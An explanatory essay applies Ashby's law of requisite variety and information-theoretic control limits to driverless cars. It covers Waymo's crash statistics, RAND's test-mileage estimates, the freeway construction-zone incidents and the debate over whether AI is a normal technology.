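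Ashby's law of requisite variety generalises this. If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes when the response is fixed, an agent with c possible responses to r possible disturbances can't reduce the number of different outcomes below r/c.

Suppose a car faces eight equally likely situations and has four responses. Each response can produce the outcome the passengers want in at most one situation, so the four together can produce it in at most four. The other four situations must end differently. There are therefore at least 8/4 = 2 different outcomes, and the passengers get the one they want at most half the time. Measured in bits, the variety left over is at least

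log₂ 8 − log₂ 4 = 3 − 2 = 1.

Ashby points out that no invention can overturn the law, because it is a fact about tables, not machines. So it applies to a superintelligence as much as to a learner driver. But the law's assumption often fails. Braking, for example, has the same good result whether a child, a dog or a fallen branch is in the road. If a response can give the same outcome in up to k situations, the minimum falls to r/(c × k). With k = 2, the four responses could be enough for all eight situations.

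A controller doesn't always need as many responses as there are disturbances, though people often quote the law as if it did. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium, which can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. Ashby contrasts a tortoise, whose shell stops bites and blows of every kind, with a fencer, who has to watch the opponent and parry each thrust. The shell, like a roof, is a shortcut that replaces many separate responses. The law leaves an agent with a lot of detail to handle only where nobody has found such a shortcut.

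Cars are not short of responses. Ashby has an exercise about a ship whose officers can choose one of 50 rudder positions every second and one of nine speeds every five seconds. They can counter at most

log₂ 50 + (log₂ 9)/5 ≈ 6.3

bits of disturbance a second. By the same reasoning, a car that chooses among 50 positions of the steering wheel and 20 levels of braking or acceleration, ten times a second, could counter about 100 bits. What it may lack is the knowledge of which response the situation calls for.

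### What a bit of information buys

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on what an agent can do with such knowledge. Let ΔH be the amount by which the agent reduces the uncertainty about what happens. Then

ΔH(with looking) ≤ ΔH(without looking) + I(X; C),

where I(X; C) is the information that the controller C gathers about the system X. Each bit it gathers buys at most one extra bit of control.

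Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and its only button switches it from one to the other. Someone in the next room who wants it off has a 50% chance of success whether or not they press the button. Seeing whether the lamp is on gives them one bit of information, which is enough to make sure it ends up off. If the button always turned the lamp off, they wouldn't need to look. By the same theorem, if errors grow fivefold with each bounce, the pinball player in the earlier example needs to observe at least log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of information per bounce to keep the ball on its path.

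Reducing uncertainty is necessary for control but not sufficient, since a car can predictably drive off the road. Touchette and Lloyd did not cover controllers that remember and learn, which their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, leaves for future work. A driverless car remembers and learns, so the theorem is only a guide here.

A more intelligent driver can't exceed the limit but may get much closer to it. A car's cameras deliver millions of bits a second, and very few of them matter. When a ball rolls out from between two parked cars, an experienced driver slows down because a child may follow, while a novice may just steer round it.

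### Rare situations keep arriving

A fleet of cars soon encounters the common situations. Suppose there are 100 common kinds, each occurring once in 1,000 miles, and 10,000 rare kinds, each occurring once in 100 million miles. After a million miles, the fleet has encountered each common kind about a thousand times but has never encountered 99 per cent of the rare ones.

The chance that a particular rare kind of situation has not turned up after M million miles is e^(−M/100). The driverless taxi company Waymo had covered 271 million miles by June 2026, which makes that chance about 7 per cent. Some 660 kinds would still be missing, and the fleet would meet one of them about every 150,000 miles. Waymo's total in March was over 220 million miles (Quartz, 2026), so its cars now drive roughly half a million miles a day and would still meet three or four new kinds daily.

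The example assumes that a driver has to meet each kind of situation to learn how to handle it. If the 10,000 rare kinds are variations on a few dozen themes, a driver who understands the themes will handle most of them correctly the first time. A superintelligence's advantage on the roads therefore depends largely on how much of the detail of driving can't be worked out from general themes.

Rare events also make it slow to prove that a car is safe. In 2016 RAND, a US research organisation, asked whether test driving could do it. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the starting figure as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of human driving. If a car causes deaths at a rate of p per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, testers need this chance to be no more than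 5 per cent when p is the human rate. This gives

n ≈ ln 20 / p = 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive the required distance. In 2016 no company had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. If one person died during the test, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. By RAND's method, showing that a car is 20 per cent safer than a human driver would take 5 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises that figure because the statistical approximation behind it is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes.

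Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the same formula requires only about 4 million miles of driving to test for them. RAND's calculation also leaves out everything known about the car before the test driving. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions first, and that the useful question is how much confidence the driving adds. This is reasonable, but it helps only if the earlier evidence is good. A simulation, for example, can't include a situation that nobody thought of and no program generated.

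### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. According to Waymo, they were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, while human drivers would have been in 3.77, a reduction of 82 per cent. These figures count every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever was at fault.

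| Crashes with an injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| All | About 1,020 | About 180 |
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Only one vehicle involved | 72 | 2 |

The human figures come from police records of crashes in the same cities. Waymo's analysts leave out freeways and adjust for the fact that its cars drive more in some districts than in others. They also raise the human rate on the assumption that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be 3.77 × 0.68 ≈ 2.56, and the reduction would still be large, at 74 per cent. Waymo admits that no perfect comparison exists.

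An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. But ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) puts the reduction at only 35 per cent in that city, compared with 76 per cent in Phoenix. Waymo itself reports a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The size of the advantage evidently depends a good deal on which crashes the analysts count and which human drivers they compare Waymo with.

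Deaths are harder to judge. Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance in RAND's calculation, but it counts deaths together with serious injuries. It had about 3 crashes involving either, compared with an expected 58. Its cars are therefore very likely less prone to serious crashes, but this doesn't directly answer RAND's question about deaths.

The table suggests that Waymo's advantage comes mostly from ordinary good driving. Its cars look in every direction at once and don't get drunk, tired or distracted, which should help most at junctions and with pedestrians. They are much less successful at avoiding being hit from behind, perhaps because many of these crashes happen when somebody else fails to brake. Like AlphaZero at chess, the cars didn't need methods that people would find strange to do much better than most people.

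### Closed lanes

The cars have had more trouble with road closures. In May 2025, according to Semafor, Waymo recalled more than 1,200 vehicles after repeated collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. On 18 May 2026 some of its cars drove into construction zones on freeways, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars to stop this from happening again.

KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that it happened again in November, when three Waymos entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame where a crew was working. Another appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which a police car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and on 11 November banned Waymo from the state's freeways until it shows that it has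 fixed the problem.

Waymo then stopped driving on freeways everywhere. It had been driving on them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 it had halted freeway rides in California.

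The ban doesn't contradict the safety record, because the record leaves out freeways. People also drive into road works, and crashes there kill several hundred people a year in the United States. But the repetition is good evidence for the detail claim. Road works are common, but crews lay out each closure differently, with cones, signs, parked lorries or someone waving a flag. Whatever Waymo changed after May did not cover the closure near Burlingame.

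Braking is also less useful as an all-purpose response on freeways. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 65 miles an hour needs almost seven times as much road to stop as one at 25. Once it has stopped, the traffic behind may hit it. In terms of Ashby's law, k is smaller on a freeway, so the car has to tell more situations apart.

Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues that overall crash rates are not enough to judge safety, because people also care about negligent driving and about risks shifting from one group to another. In the case of the closures, even if driverless cars made freeways safer on average, construction workers would have good reason to object to a new danger that falls mainly on them.

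### Reducing the variety

Engineers can make driving easier by reducing the number of situations a car has to handle by itself. Waymo runs its cars only on roads it has mapped in advance, Quartz notes. The map shows details such as where the lanes run and which light controls which lane. But a road closure makes the map wrong, so the map helps the car least when the road is unfamiliar.

When a car is unsure what to do, it can ask a person in a control room, who looks at the car's camera images and suggests a route or answers a question. This works as long as the cars don't all ask at once. If each of 3,000 cars needs one minute of help an hour, 50 people can handle the work. If all 3,000 ask in the same minute, the last car waits an hour. Something similar happened in December 2025, when a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. So many Waymos asked for confirmation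 at dark junctions that some waited there and blocked traffic.

A car that can't get help in time can pull over and stop. This shortcut is the closest thing it has to the button that always turns the lamp off, because on a quiet street stopping is a safe response to many different kinds of trouble. But the passengers don't get where they wanted to go, and a fire engine may need the space.

Other people could also simplify the roads. If crews recorded every closure in a shared database, cars could avoid closed roads without having to recognise cones. Someone would still have to enter each closure and remove it when the work finished.

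A different approach is to make the car better at interpreting its surroundings. Older systems learned to drive mainly from recordings of driving. A general model that has also learned from text and pictures on the internet may be able to interpret a flagman's signals, or predict that a badly tied mattress could fall off the car in front, even if no car in the fleet has encountered either. It can then respond to a new situation by combining familiar actions. Developers also use such models to simulate scenes that are too rare or dangerous to film.

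This should help in cases like a traffic break, because a traffic break follows a simple rule that drivers can read about. But the model has to answer quickly. At 65 miles an hour a car covers 29 metres a second, so an answer that takes three seconds may come too late. The model also has to be right almost every time, and a few impressive examples don't show that it is.

### Capability and reliability

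Narayanan and Kapoor, in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, call this difference the "capability-reliability gap". On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have an injury crash about once in 265,000 miles, so they complete 99.9996 per cent of miles without one. A car that completed 99.9 per cent of miles without one would look excellent in a 50-mile demonstration, but it would have an injury crash about every 1,000 miles. Some engineers expect each additional nine in that percentage to take about as much work as the one before.

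Narayanan and Kapoor compare driving with AlphaZero's training, where better play produced better data to learn from. The training took only a few hours because lost practice games harmed nobody. The same process took more than two decades for cars because developers could put more cars on the road only after showing that the previous stage was safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever mistakes have serious consequences and nobody can simulate the task well. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes a long chain of causes between an improvement in what AI can do and its effect on society.

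AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours. Driverless cars took longer because their software learned less from each mile. The project sees no reason for future AI to remain worse than people at learning from experience, or even to stop at the human level.

The reply is a strong argument about learning, because a teenager starts with sixteen years of experience of objects and people, and general models now start with something comparable. But a "passable" driver may not be a reliable one. New teenage drivers crash far more often than experienced ones, so people also take years to become reliable. Learning faster also wouldn't reduce the distance that RAND calculated a car must drive to prove it is safe. A car that drove perfectly from its first day would still need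 about 275 million miles to show, by driving alone, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

Examiners license a teenager after a short test because they already know a lot about how people behave, but they don't know this about a new kind of mind. A superintelligence might supply other evidence, such as a computer-checked proof that its car always leaves enough room to stop. The proof would depend on assumptions about tyres, sensors and other drivers, and somebody would have to test those assumptions on real roads.

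The project also argues that the boldest users will set the pace at which AI spreads. It cites a survey in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. In driving, however, the cautious company has done best so far. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, Waymo was cautious and became the leader. Its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and then its business, and Uber had to sell its driverless unit. A company can't hide a fleet of driverless taxis the way a doctor can consult a chatbot in private, so regulators may set the pace on roads even if the boldest users set it in offices.

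oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts the gap and the slow spread of AI where safety matters, but thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor still understate AI's impact. The history of driverless cars is compatible with this view. Progress was slow for most of two decades, but Waymo's cars covered nearly a fifth of all their miles in the three months to June 2026.

Waiting for proof can also do harm. Semafor cites a 2017 RAND report which found that introducing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than people, rather than waiting until they are much safer, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Part of this gain comes from starting early, which means accepting crashes that later, better cars would have avoided.
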